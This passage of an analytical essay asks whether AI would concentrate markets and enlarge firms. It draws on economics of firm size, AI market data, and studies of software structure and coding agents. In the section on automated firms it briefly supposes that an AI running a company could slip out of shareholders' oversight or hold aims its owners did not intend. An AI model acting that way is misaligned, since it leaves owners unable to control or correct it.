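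Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each answer costs a tenth of a cent. If customers want a trillion answers a year, a single developer spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion on answers, or 0.2 cents per answer. If four developers share those customers, each must train a model. The three extra training runs add only competition, and they raise total spending to $5 billion, or 0.5 cents per answer.

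Vipra and Korinek added several other forces. One model can plan holidays and find errors in code, so a developer can spread its costs over many industries. Skilled researchers, chips and good data are scarce, and early entrants can secure them first. Conversations with users provide material for further training, though Vipra and Korinek considered this a minor advantage at the time. They wrote that, in the limit, developers "may compete for the entire economy", which comes close to Marx's second end point. They expected fierce competition among less capable models, but only one or very few leaders among the most capable.

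When they wrote this, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. A year later the picture had changed. As Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, reported, 14 companies had by then built models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on a popular public ranking. In that ranking, people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, and each model receives a score from its wins and losses. The probability that model A beats model B is

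P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where *d* is A's score minus B's. In September 2024, OpenAI's best model scored 1316 and Meta's scored 1266. That is a difference of 50 points, which gives OpenAI's model a 57% chance of winning any one comparison. Yet Meta's model was in fifth place, and anyone could download it free of charge. Even the original GPT-4, at 1186, would have won about a third of the time against the leader.

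The company in third place, Elon Musk's xAI, was only 17 months old. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 18 months, and many observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models. In the extreme form of this, which economists call Bertrand competition, firms selling nearly the same thing undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of making one more unit. In the example above, that price would be a tenth of a cent, and none of the four developers would recover its $1 billion.

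Such competition is good for customers, but it may not last. Developers can keep selling at that price only while investors pay for the next training run, and investors pay because they hope for large profits later. Korinek and Vipra therefore still thought that economies of scale might eventually concentrate the market, especially if one developer made a breakthrough that put it far ahead. Their first paper had inferred an enduring tendency from a lead that lasted about a year, a small example of the overconfidence that Hanson complained about. But a year of competition does not refute the tendency either, since American industry took most of a century to concentrate.

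More recent figures also point to competition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports in *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models on offer from 22 to 453. It also counted the developers whose models were the best available at some price. Their number rose from two to eight in three years, and all eight were from the United States or China. A developer typically held such a position for only a few months.

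That count includes companies whose models are good for their price but not among the most capable. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail by some months. Such a short lead limits what the leaders can charge for most work, because customers who don't need the best model can wait or switch. The same lead could matter much more in a race to automate research or in a conflict.

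Prices have continued to fall. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year.

The rapid turnover among the leaders is better evidence of competition than falling prices, since even a monopolist might lower its prices when its own costs collapse. The OECD noted that agents use far more text per task than chatbots do, so the cost of using AI at scale may be rising even as individual answers get cheaper.

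This growth in use complicates the natural monopoly argument. If customers in the example wanted ten trillion answers a year instead of one trillion, the cost per answer would be 0.11 cents with a single developer and would average 0.14 cents with four. The difference would be only 0.03 cents, compared with 0.3 cents at one trillion answers. A market has room for more competitors if it grows faster than the cost of training, and fewer if it grows more slowly.

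The cost of training has grown very quickly, and GPT-4 reportedly cost over $100 million to train. Vipra and Korinek cited a projection that, if models kept growing at the then-current rate, the computing power for one training run would cost more than the entire output of the United States by 2036. Hardly anyone would be able to afford to compete long before then. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the OECD cited a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

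Some parts of the supply chain already look much as Engels predicted. In early 2024, Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run their models, according to an estimate Korinek and Vipra cited. Three companies had 74% of the world market for cloud computing in 2023, according to figures the OECD used. The OECD worried that firms that own several stages of production could favour their own models, bundle them with other services, or give only selected partners access to their best systems. Such selective access would be hard to detect in public rankings, and the leading developers do have stronger models than the ones they sell.

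Large companies have also been absorbing smaller ones, sometimes without formally buying them. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of a start-up called Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with other start-ups. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and has also bought the coding tool Cursor. These purchases have not yet made SpaceX a leader in AI. Buying up existing steel companies did not guarantee that U.S. Steel would outperform its competitors either.

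Vipra and Korinek thought all of this could change if models became able to improve themselves even slightly. They expected that progress would then be fast and sustained, and that only established companies that invested even more heavily in everything at once would gain lasting advantages. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research, so this condition is at least partly met. Whether this produces a lasting leader depends on how quickly rivals can get the same help. A developer could build on its lead with every generation by keeping its best research model to itself, but selling access to the model would also speed up its competitors.

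## What limits the size of firms, and whether AI would remove the limit

A developer with a lasting lead in AI would have to decide how much of the economy to run itself. It could keep selling access to its models to other firms, or it could reserve the models for its own use and compete with those firms in insurance, drug development and everything else. Hanson thought that efficiency usually favours firms far smaller than one that competes in every industry. The theories behind his view explain why large organisations become hard to manage, but they mostly assume that people do the managing and the work.

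### Coase's question

Economists in the 1930s usually described the economy as coordinating itself through prices. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that this does not describe the inside of a firm, where a worker changes departments because a manager orders it, regardless of relative prices. Coase asked why firms exist at all if markets work so well.

His answer was that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each job. Long-term contracts are especially hard to write, because the buyer doesn't yet know exactly what they will want. An employment contract avoids much of this, because the employee agrees to follow orders within limits in return for a wage, and the employer works out the details later. Economists now call the cost of finding, negotiating and enforcing a deal on a market a transaction cost.

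If firms save on these costs, Coase asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He suggested three reasons:

- Each additional activity may cost more to organise than the one before.
- The person in charge may make more mistakes as the activities multiply, and fail to put people and equipment where they are worth most.
- A large firm may have to pay more for what it needs, for example because able managers would rather run a small business than a department of a big one.

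Coase expected a firm to have higher organising costs and make more mistakes when its activities are far apart, varied or exposed to changing prices. A growing firm usually has to take on such activities.

His rule was that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. Suppose a furniture maker is considering doing its own delivery, upholstery, advertising and legal work. Besides the cost of the work itself, organising these jobs internally would cost $20,000, $50,000, $90,000 and $140,000 a year respectively, because each added job stretches the managers further. Finding and dealing with an outside supplier would cost $80,000 for each job. The firm should therefore do its own delivery and upholstery, and buy in the advertising and legal work.

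Coase noticed that even if some transactions were always cheaper on a market, a single firm could still organise all the others. His explanation for why there are many firms therefore depends on organising costs, mistakes or input prices rising as a firm grows. If AI stopped all three from rising, his theory would no longer explain why there is more than one firm.

### Make or buy

Coase's idea was hard to test. Critics complained that one could explain almost anything by choosing suitable transaction costs, as Oliver Williamson acknowledged in *The Logic of Economic Organization* (1988). Williamson's own work, for which he shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, predicted more definitely when a firm will make what it needs and when it will buy it.

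The most important factor was how much value an asset loses if its owner has to use it for a different customer. Williamson argued in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), that simple contracts usually work well when a supplier's equipment would suit many buyers. If the equipment suits only one buyer, the two sides depend on each other once the supplier has paid for it. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so after a big enough surprise either side may try to take advantage of the other. That risk makes common ownership more attractive.

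Williamson's 1988 article takes an example from Thomas Palay's study of American railways. The railways carried car parts in extra-large wagons, which any carmaker could use, and secured the parts with racks that each fitted only one carmaker's parts. At first the railways owned both. The wagons caused little trouble, but problems developed over the racks, and the carmakers ended up owning most of them. By the same reasoning, most companies should pay to use a general-purpose AI model, because its developer can sell it to anyone. They have more reason to own a system that works only with their own machinery.

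The theory assumes that people have limited foresight, which Williamson called bounded rationality, and that some will deceive others for their own benefit, which he called opportunism. He thought the contractual problems would vanish if either assumption were false. People with perfect foresight could write a contract that covered every situation, and perfectly honest people could agree to settle any surprise fairly.

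### Why not merge and leave the parts alone?

This explains why some mergers are profitable, but not why firms can't keep merging indefinitely. Suppose a firm buys its supplier and promises to intervene only when that would produce a net gain. The supplier should then do at least as well as it did on its own. The firm could repeat this with every company in the economy, as Klein (2006) explained in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*. Williamson called this policy selective intervention and argued that it was impossible.

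Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, summarised his reasons. An owner who becomes a salaried manager no longer pays to replace worn-out equipment, and head office cannot easily measure the wear, so the manager takes less care of the equipment. Head office might let the manager keep a share of the division's profits, but it also sets the prices at which divisions trade with one another, and can eliminate those profits by charging the division more for supplies such as steel. It also cannot easily commit to rewarding inventions in full or leaving promotion prospects unchanged. Large firms therefore tend to use weaker incentives, and their managers make less effort than independent owners would.

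Foss objected that these are mostly costs of merging and do not show that intervention itself is harmful. He also thought the argument depends on courts reliably enforcing contracts between separate firms. In countries where they don't, agreements may hold better inside a large firm than between separate firms. A commenter added that business groups in developing countries are often more profitable than specialised firms. The limit on size therefore depends partly on how well people outside the firm can make and enforce agreements.

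AI staff would weaken Williamson's reply in a different way. In his account, managers need a share of the profits or they would take less care. If an AI manager takes just as much care without a share, head office doesn't have to promise it anything, and selective intervention might succeed. Williamson's puzzle would then be an argument for the single giant firm.

### Losing control

Williamson had earlier modelled a different limit mathematically, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). A manager can supervise only so many people, so a bigger firm needs more levels of management. Instructions going down and reports going up both lose some of their content along the way. As evidence, he cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and drawings along a chain. In one, eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl in turn, each from the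 previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out the model. Let *α* be the fraction of a subordinate's work that serves the superior's aims, *s* the number of people each manager supervises, and *n* the number of levels, including the top manager and the production workers. Instructions then go through *n* − 1 handovers. If every handover loses the same proportion and nobody repairs the losses, the share of the top manager's intentions that survives is

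A = α^(n−1).

With ten people under each manager, a firm with a million production workers has seven levels and six handovers between them. If each level passes on 90% of what it receives, 53% of what the top manager intends reaches the workers. If each level passes on 99% instead, 94% reaches them.

Williamson then worked out how large the most profitable firm would be. Let *P* be the price of the product, *r* the cost per unit apart from wages, and *w₀* the wage of a production worker. People at each level earn *β* times as much as those directly below them. If one fully effective worker makes one unit, profit is approximately

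(P − r)(αs)^(n−1) − w₀sⁿ/(s − β).

The first term is revenue after non-wage costs, and the second is the total wage bill. Each extra level multiplies the wage bill by *s* but output by only *αs*, so wages must eventually overtake revenue.

Suppose a fully effective worker produces output worth twice their wage after other costs, and each manager supervises ten people and earns twice what each of them earns. If *α* is 0.9, the most profitable firm has five levels and 10,000 production workers, and a firm with six levels loses money. If *α* is 0.99, the most profitable firm has 47 levels and far more workers than there are people on Earth. The model assumes that the firm can sell any amount at the same price, so it doesn't give a realistic size. But a fairly modest improvement in communication is enough to remove the limit for practical purposes.

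Economists have also disputed whether the losses must accumulate this way. Calvo and Wellisz showed in 1978 that the losses don't limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn thought this result needed implausible extra assumptions. They argued that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable and that better technology can only delay this.

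Their evidence was a simulation of one boss and one perfectly obedient worker, who exchanged slightly garbled messages over 100 rounds. Control collapsed in eight of the ten runs they reported, and in the other two when they ran those for longer. An earlier version of the simulation produced no collapse. The collapse appeared only after they assumed that a poor request for information leads to a disproportionately poor answer. Experiments on human memory gave some support for this assumption, but they are a weak basis for a law about all organisations, especially those without human members.

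### A firm staffed by copies

Managing people may be the main obstacle to a firm's growth. *Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 1997) reviewed the research and concluded that the number of employees a firm can effectively manage determines its maximum size, although nobody had coherently measured the disadvantages of size. This fits the American record, in which employment has become much less concentrated than assets. A firm staffed by AI might avoid this obstacle altogether.

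The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described such a firm in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagined AI that can do almost anything a person can, and gave his picture a 25% chance of being roughly right.

Patel used Google as his example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports and about 30,000 middle managers. An AI version of Pichai could replace each of those managers with a copy of itself. A central AI, "mega-Sundar", would learn from everything the copies saw and send out new copies with what it had learned. The AIs could exchange the internal patterns of their neural networks directly, without putting everything into words. Patel thought it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for the central AI alone,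 since a single good decision could be worth billions.

An AI firm could copy both individuals and successful teams as easily as it copies a program. Patel took up the essayist Gwern Branwen's question of why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, whom nobody can copy.

Patel's firm would have common ownership and, if all went well, common goals. It would still be made up of different parts, with a good deal of internal structure, because he expected many of the copies to be specialists. A copy that runs a data centre, for example, might know every component in the building.

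Some of the limits on the size of human firms look much weaker for AI. Coase's point that able managers may prefer to run their own small businesses mostly doesn't apply, because AIs have no such preference unless training gives them one. Distorted reports should also matter less. The central AI could send the same instruction to a million copies at once, and could check any department's original records whenever a summary seemed doubtful. In Williamson's model, this reduces both the number of times information passes between levels and the amount lost each time.

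It is less clear whether AI would remove the limit on attention. A firm can buy more attention by buying more computing power, but a bigger firm also has more to attend to. Ten departments form 45 pairs that can affect each other, and a thousand departments form 499,500. If most of those pairs matter, the computing cost of keeping track of them rises much faster than the firm grows, and Coase's first limit still applies. If most don't matter, the firm is what Simon called nearly decomposable, and central management can safely ignore most of the details.

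Patel claimed that employees' private aims would stop being a problem, because the copies would all work for the company. This holds only if training gave them the aims the owner wanted and if, as in the argument about GPT-4, those aims survive very different instructions. Patel expected a worse conflict between the AI running the company, which would know everything about it, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. Canbäck explains that Williamson had listed senior managers' freedom from shareholder control among the disadvantages of large firms, and AI could increase that freedom.

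Of the limits on a firm's size, mistakes are the hardest to remove by copying managers, because thirty thousand copies of one manager may all make the same mistake. In a market, a firm that misjudges its customers loses money to firms that judged them differently. Patel accepted that planning inside a firm needs this outside check from profit and loss, so he did not think one firm would inevitably absorb the economy.

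Ludwig von Mises made a related argument about socialism in 1920. If one owner holds all the machines, mines and factories, nobody buys or sells them, so there are no real prices to show where each would be most useful. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, preferred this explanation of the limits to firms over Williamson's. The argument also applies to an AI owner, however intelligent, unless it can work out what these assets are worth without market prices. But the lack of prices is a serious problem for a firm only when it has replaced most of the markets it would otherwise learn from. A company with a tenth of the economy still has rivals and sees outside prices for nearly everything it uses. The arguments about mistakes and prices are therefore much stronger against a single owner than against ten enormous ones.

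### Hayek's knowledge problem

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central control also fails because the centre cannot get the information it needs. He was replying to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Much of that information, he wrote, is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorries are travelling half empty or where there is surplus stock. People often know such things without being able to write them down, and the facts may change before a report reaches the centre, so Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

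Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig of Harvard asked whether this still holds if AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), they argued that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that a company can move, for instance by learning skills from records of how experts work. It also lets headquarters take in and use far more of that data. Hayek's shopkeeper knew what local customers liked, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn it from detailed sales records.

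Their model has a headquarters and two managers, who might run cafés in a chain. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts effort into something no contract can specify, such as getting to know the neighbourhood's tastes. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. The managers can cooperate with each other only if headquarters takes part.

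Let *v* be the value of a manager's extra effort when the manager works with headquarters and only one café is involved. If headquarters controls both cafés, coordination raises this value to *λv*, where *λ* is at least 1. A manager who owns a café but works alone gets *αv*, where *α* measures local independence and is between 0 and 1. This *α* is unrelated to Williamson's.

The three parties can join in six orders. In three of them, a manager joins before headquarters, and extra effort is worth *αv* to a manager who owns the café and nothing to one who doesn't. In one order, the manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager. The effort then adds *λv* if headquarters owns both cafés, and *v* if the managers own them. In the remaining two orders the manager joins last, and ownership makes no difference. Central ownership therefore gives managers more reason to make an effort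 when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If a manager working alone could achieve 20% of the value, coordination would have to increase the value of effort by more than 60%.

Hayek's argument changes the result. Suppose that only the local manager can hold the local knowledge and a café is useless without it. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café until that café's manager joins, so *λv* falls to *v* and local ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters copy the knowledge, the original condition applies again.

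Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then limited how much headquarters could handle. With *N* managers and the capacity to deal with *K* of their cafés, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés with *α* at 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about six if headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, but by just over 1.2 if it can keep track of all 100.

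The model shows clearly how cheaper information could favour larger firms, but it leaves out much of what Coase and Williamson worried about. For instance, it assumes that headquarters makes no mistakes and that messages are never distorted. It also rules out cooperation between managers, which matters a great deal. If two café owners could use AI to share supplies and coordinate their menus directly, owning their cafés would be worth more to them, and headquarters would need a larger advantage to justify taking over.

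Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discussed other reasons for keeping decisions local. Some situations are too rare to produce much data, and some decisions must be made faster than a signal can travel to the centre and back. Even machines cannot foresee everything a contract should cover, partly because other machines keep creating new possibilities. Voters may also insist that people make certain decisions. But the two economists expected these exceptions to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improved.

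### Cheaper markets

Coase had already seen that a technology can make firms either larger or smaller. In the main text of his article, he expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms by making distant operations easier to manage. In a footnote, he added that most inventions also change the cost of using markets. If the telephone reduced that cost by more than it reduced the cost of organising work within a firm, it would make firms smaller.

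Suppose AI halves the furniture maker's costs of organising the four jobs, to $10,000, $25,000, $45,000 and $70,000. If dealing with an outside supplier still costs $80,000, the firm should take on all four. If that cost also halves, to $40,000, the firm should do only delivery and upholstery, as before. If it drops to $20,000, the firm should keep only delivery.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) focused on the costs of using the market. AI agents may be able to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them very cheaply. An agent can ask for hundreds of quotes at once, or spend months negotiating a holiday rental. The paper predicted significant shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy. If AI reduces these costs enough, a small company could use outside suppliers to do what only a large one can organise today.

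But making deals easier can create new problems. When AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, employers receive too many and find it harder to choose. Sellers may make their prices more confusing to defeat buyers' agents. A shopping site that gives customers an agent can make it favour the site's own products. Shahidi and colleagues also recalled that many economists had expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely didn't happen.

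AI agents would not automatically solve the railway rack problem. Faster negotiation helps a supplier find a customer, but a supplier that has bought equipment only one customer can use still has to trust that customer. Better contracts would help, and so would agents whose honesty both sides could check.

Williamson's remark about opportunism matters here because separate firms would have less reason to merge if AI agents were reliably honest with everyone, since the firms could trust each other's agents. A giant firm gains an advantage only if its copies can trust one another more than they can trust outsiders. Patel assumes this advantage, but whether real firms would have it depends on how easily one company can verify what another company's AI will do. Neither Patel nor Shahidi and colleagues try to settle that question.

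### Evidence from earlier technology

The largest firms' share of American sales kept growing after the late 1990s, when many business writers expected the internet to shrink firms. These writers focused on how the internet lowered the cost of using markets, but companies were also using computers to lower Coase's other cost, that of managing work inside the firm.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig described how this happened in shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a program at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to call in extra staff. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each would stock. Independent single-shop businesses had about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 and about a third by 2007. The four largest retailers' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s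 to more than 40%.

Shops also grew for other reasons, such as cheaper imports and the spread of out-of-town stores, so these figures do not isolate the effect of computers. Studies of individual firms are more helpful. Brynjolfsson and earlier co-authors found that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than number of employees. This would fit with computers letting the same number of managers control more business, and it suggests that the cost of organising has often fallen at least as fast as the cost of using markets.

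The same evidence is a poor guide to how far the process can go. The computers at Mrs. Fields issued instructions to human staff, and a program that could schedule baking couldn't run an insurer, whereas a general AI model could do both. The closest the 2025 paper came to a direct test was Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model made all the main decisions for a small shop and failed to make a profit. Models have improved greatly since then, but a single shop would still reveal little about the cost of managing a thousand. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig left later research to determine whether firms that adopt AI centralise their decisions, and whether industries that use more of it become more concentrated.

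## Large programs without structure: the record, and software written by AI

Hanson's second premise was that novices greatly overestimate how easy it is to build large software systems without structure. A program without structure is the hand-written counterpart of a system unified in its network. Changing one line of such a program may break almost any other. The history of software bears on AI more directly than the history of firms does, because AI is itself software.

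### The discovery that size was a problem

In October 1968, NATO's Science Committee gathered about fifty programmers, managers and academics in Garmisch, Bavaria, to discuss why so many large software projects went wrong. The organisers called the subject "software engineering", a deliberately provocative phrase when programmers had little of the discipline of bridge builders. Peter Naur and Brian Randell published a record, *Software Engineering* (1969). At the meeting, Kenneth Kolence objected to talk of a crisis, because payroll and sorting programs worked well enough. He thought the trouble lay with large systems, which were beyond existing methods. Douglas McIlroy of Bell Labs proposed an industry that would sell standard program components from catalogues, a remedy that resembles Drexler's services.

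The best-documented case is OS/360, the operating system for IBM's new line of computers. Frederick Brooks, who managed its early development, described it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). More than a thousand people worked on it at its peak, and IBM put about 5,000 person-years into it between 1963 and 1966. It came out late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate.

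Brooks concluded that adding people to a late project makes it later. Someone has to divide up the remaining work again and train the newcomers, and everyone then has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. If every pair needed to talk for half an hour a week, each person would spend 4.5 hours a week talking in a team of 10 and 49.5 hours in a team of 100, which is more than most people work.

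Structure removes most of this burden. If the 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, 495 pairs have to keep in touch instead of 4,950. But this works only if each team has its own part of the program, so that its programmers can usually ignore what the other teams are doing.

Brooks admitted that he chose the wrong team to write the specification for OS/360, a mistake he thought had cost IBM millions of dollars. Ten experienced designers offered to write it in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager promised that his 150 programmers could do it on time, and Brooks chose them, partly because they would otherwise have had nothing to do. They finished three months late, taking as long as the designers had asked for. Brooks estimated that the lack of a coherent design then added a year to the debugging. He had just managed the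 design of the computers OS/360 would run on, so he was not one of the novices Hanson blamed for this kind of overconfidence.

### Two designs for the same program

OS/360's managers tried to keep programmers informed by giving them a workbook that described the whole system. After six months it was about five feet thick, and roughly 150 pages of changes arrived every day. In 1972 David Parnas, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended instead that programmers know as little as possible about the insides of one another's modules.

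His paper, *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes a list of titles, rotates each title so that every word comes first once, and prints the results in alphabetical order. *Decline and Fall* also appears as "and Fall Decline" and "Fall Decline and", so a reader can find it under any of its words.

The flowchart design has a module for each step (input, rotation, sorting and output) and one more to run them in order. These modules work directly on the same stored data, so they all depend on how it is laid out. In the information-hiding design, each module hides one design decision from the others. For example, only the line-storage module depends on how the computer stores the titles. The other modules call it to get a particular character of a particular word.

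Parnas then considered five changes someone might want to make. The table lists the modules a programmer would have to alter for each.

| Change | Flowchart design | Information-hiding design |
|---|---|---|
| Read the titles in a new format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all the titles in main memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Stop packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
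| Store every rotated title in full instead of keeping an index | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
| Sort entries as the output needs them instead of all at once | Sorting, output | Sorting |

If altering each module takes a day, these changes take 16 days in the flowchart design and five in the information-hiding design. Both designs divide the program into modules, but to make a program easy to change, the module boundaries also have to enclose the decisions that are likely to change.

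Parnas warned that hiding information could slow a program down because the modules make many small calls to one another. He also noted that the two designs might produce the same running program. A computer can run the program without this structure, which exists for whoever has to write, understand or change the program.

In 1975, Brooks thought it would be disastrous to depend on getting every interface exactly right. In the 1995 edition of his book, he wrote that Parnas had been right about information hiding and that he himself had been wrong.

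### How programs age

The computer scientist Meir Lehman studied how OS/360 and other programs changed over many releases. The number of modules in OS/360 grew steadily, but the number that each release affected grew exponentially. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980), Lehman proposed as a law that a program becomes more complex as people keep changing it, unless somebody works to prevent this. He applied the law to programs that must keep up with a changing world, such as a payroll system, but not to programs that only have to meet a fixed specification, such as one that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

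Lehman's law is hard to refute, because if a program stayed tidy, he could say that somebody had worked on it. His expectation that growing complexity would slow a program's growth is easier to test. In 2000, Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found that the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, had instead grown faster and faster for six years. More than half of its code was drivers for particular devices, and these drivers interact very little with one another. Linux could grow this way largely because most of the new code did not make the rest more complex.

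In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin compared Linux with Mozilla, the web browser whose code Netscape published in 1998. They measured propagation cost, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files. Suppose file A relies on B, B on C, and C on D. A change to D could affect all four files, a change to C three, a change to B two, and a change to A only itself. That makes 10 out of a possible 16, or 62.5%. If A relied only on B, and C only on D, the propagation cost would be 6 out of 16, or 37.5%.

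Mozilla's propagation cost was about 17% when Netscape released it, roughly three times that of a version of Linux with a similar number of files. Before the end of the year, programmers redesigned Mozilla to make it easier for outsiders to contribute, which reduced the figure to less than 3%. Netscape had built a leading commercial product despite the original tangled design.

The same three researchers later compared several pairs of similar products. In every pair, the loosely connected volunteers had produced a more modular program than the company's close-knit team. People who can easily talk to one another have less need for clean interfaces. By this reasoning, AI agents that share everything they know might produce more tangled programs than people do.

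### Mud, and the price of dividing

The strongest evidence against Hanson's premise is that programs with little structure are very common. In *Big Ball of Mud* (1997), Brian Foote and Joseph Yoder thought that the most common software design in practice was a sprawling, haphazard system. They found good reasons for this. Programmers have deadlines, customers can't see the structure they would be paying for, and at the start of a project nobody may know where to divide the program. Foote and Yoder did not recommend this design for a system that had to last, but they thought it could be a sensible way to begin.

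Dividing a system can also cost more than it saves. In 2023, Amazon's Prime Video described a tool that checked video streams for faults such as frozen pictures. The engineers had built the tool from separate services, which ran on different machines and passed video frames through online storage. It hit a limit at about 5% of the load they expected, and moving the frames was expensive. The engineers then put all the components into a single process, which kept the frames in memory and cut the running cost by 90%.

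The engineers joined the tool's components into one unit but kept most of its internal structure and reused much of the components' code. Many programmers nevertheless took the change as a defeat for modular software. When there were later too many fault detectors for one machine, the engineers ran several copies of the tool, each with different detectors.

People can build large programs without much structure, and often do so profitably, but they tend to underestimate how much it will cost to keep changing such programs. Premise 2 therefore counts against an unstructured AI only if somebody has to keep modifying it piece by piece.

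### Whose limit is it?

Much of that burden seems to come from human limits. The 150 pages of changes that OS/360's programmers received each day would come to perhaps 100,000 tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models read. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) cites figures of about four million tokens for a coding agent's average task in a standard benchmark. An agent could read the day's changes about forty times with that many tokens.

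Other difficulties come from the program itself. If a change to one file could affect 17% of the others, something has to check those files, however fast it reads. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) recorded many failures caused by such changes while agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch. An agent working on a compiler added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break, although every line that imports other code ends that way. It then ran 27 tests of its own, all on one-line programs, and missed the fault. Lyu and colleagues could identify the cause of 49 breakages, and 30 of those happened because an agent altered code that every input passes through.

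Trivedi and Schmitt tested more directly whether clean code helps an AI. They made six pairs of programs, identical in behavior within each pair, by having agents either degrade a clean program or clean up a messy one. In the messy versions, for example, short functions had been merged into longer ones, and the same logic might appear in several places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials. It succeeded equally often on both, but on clean code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

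This is good evidence that untidy code hinders an agent only slightly. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of modules, because both programs in a pair shared the same architecture. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness, so they had no commercial reason to find such a small effect. Similarly, *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) found no significant difference in how often Claude Code broke programs when the code was easy for people to read, although medium-sized, less capable models broke such programs less often.

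Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI code in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* and found a larger effect, from a different cause. They removed the bodies of some functions in real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the replacements that passed the project's existing tests. An agent then had to make a further change, starting from either the original human code or the replacement. Across four models and four sets of tasks, agents did worse when starting from AI-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the largest drop in success rate was 13.1 percentage points.

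Standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain the gap. The failures were associated with small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. Both versions had the same function names and inputs, so their interfaces looked identical, but other code relied on behaviour that the interfaces did not specify. Brooks worried about this problem with hidden modules, and reading code faster does not solve it. However, the results come from models from 2025 and early 2026, and Patel and colleagues tried each combination only once per task.

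If agents take over most programming, the useful structure will be whatever helps agents make changes, and people may not be able to follow it. Drexler hopes people can supervise AI through its interfaces. That requires boundaries people can read, and software designed only to be efficient for machines might not keep them.

### Agents that live with their own code

Most tests of coding agents give them a program that people have already organised. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead makes agents start from nothing and then extend their own code. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its old code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests that will score it. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later stages add two more programming languages, then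 searches by grammatical pattern, then automatic corrections, then three further languages. An agent that wrote special rules for Python everywhere has to rewrite them repeatedly.

The benchmark measures what it calls structural erosion, the extent to which complexity collects in a few overgrown functions. Each function *f* has a mass

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

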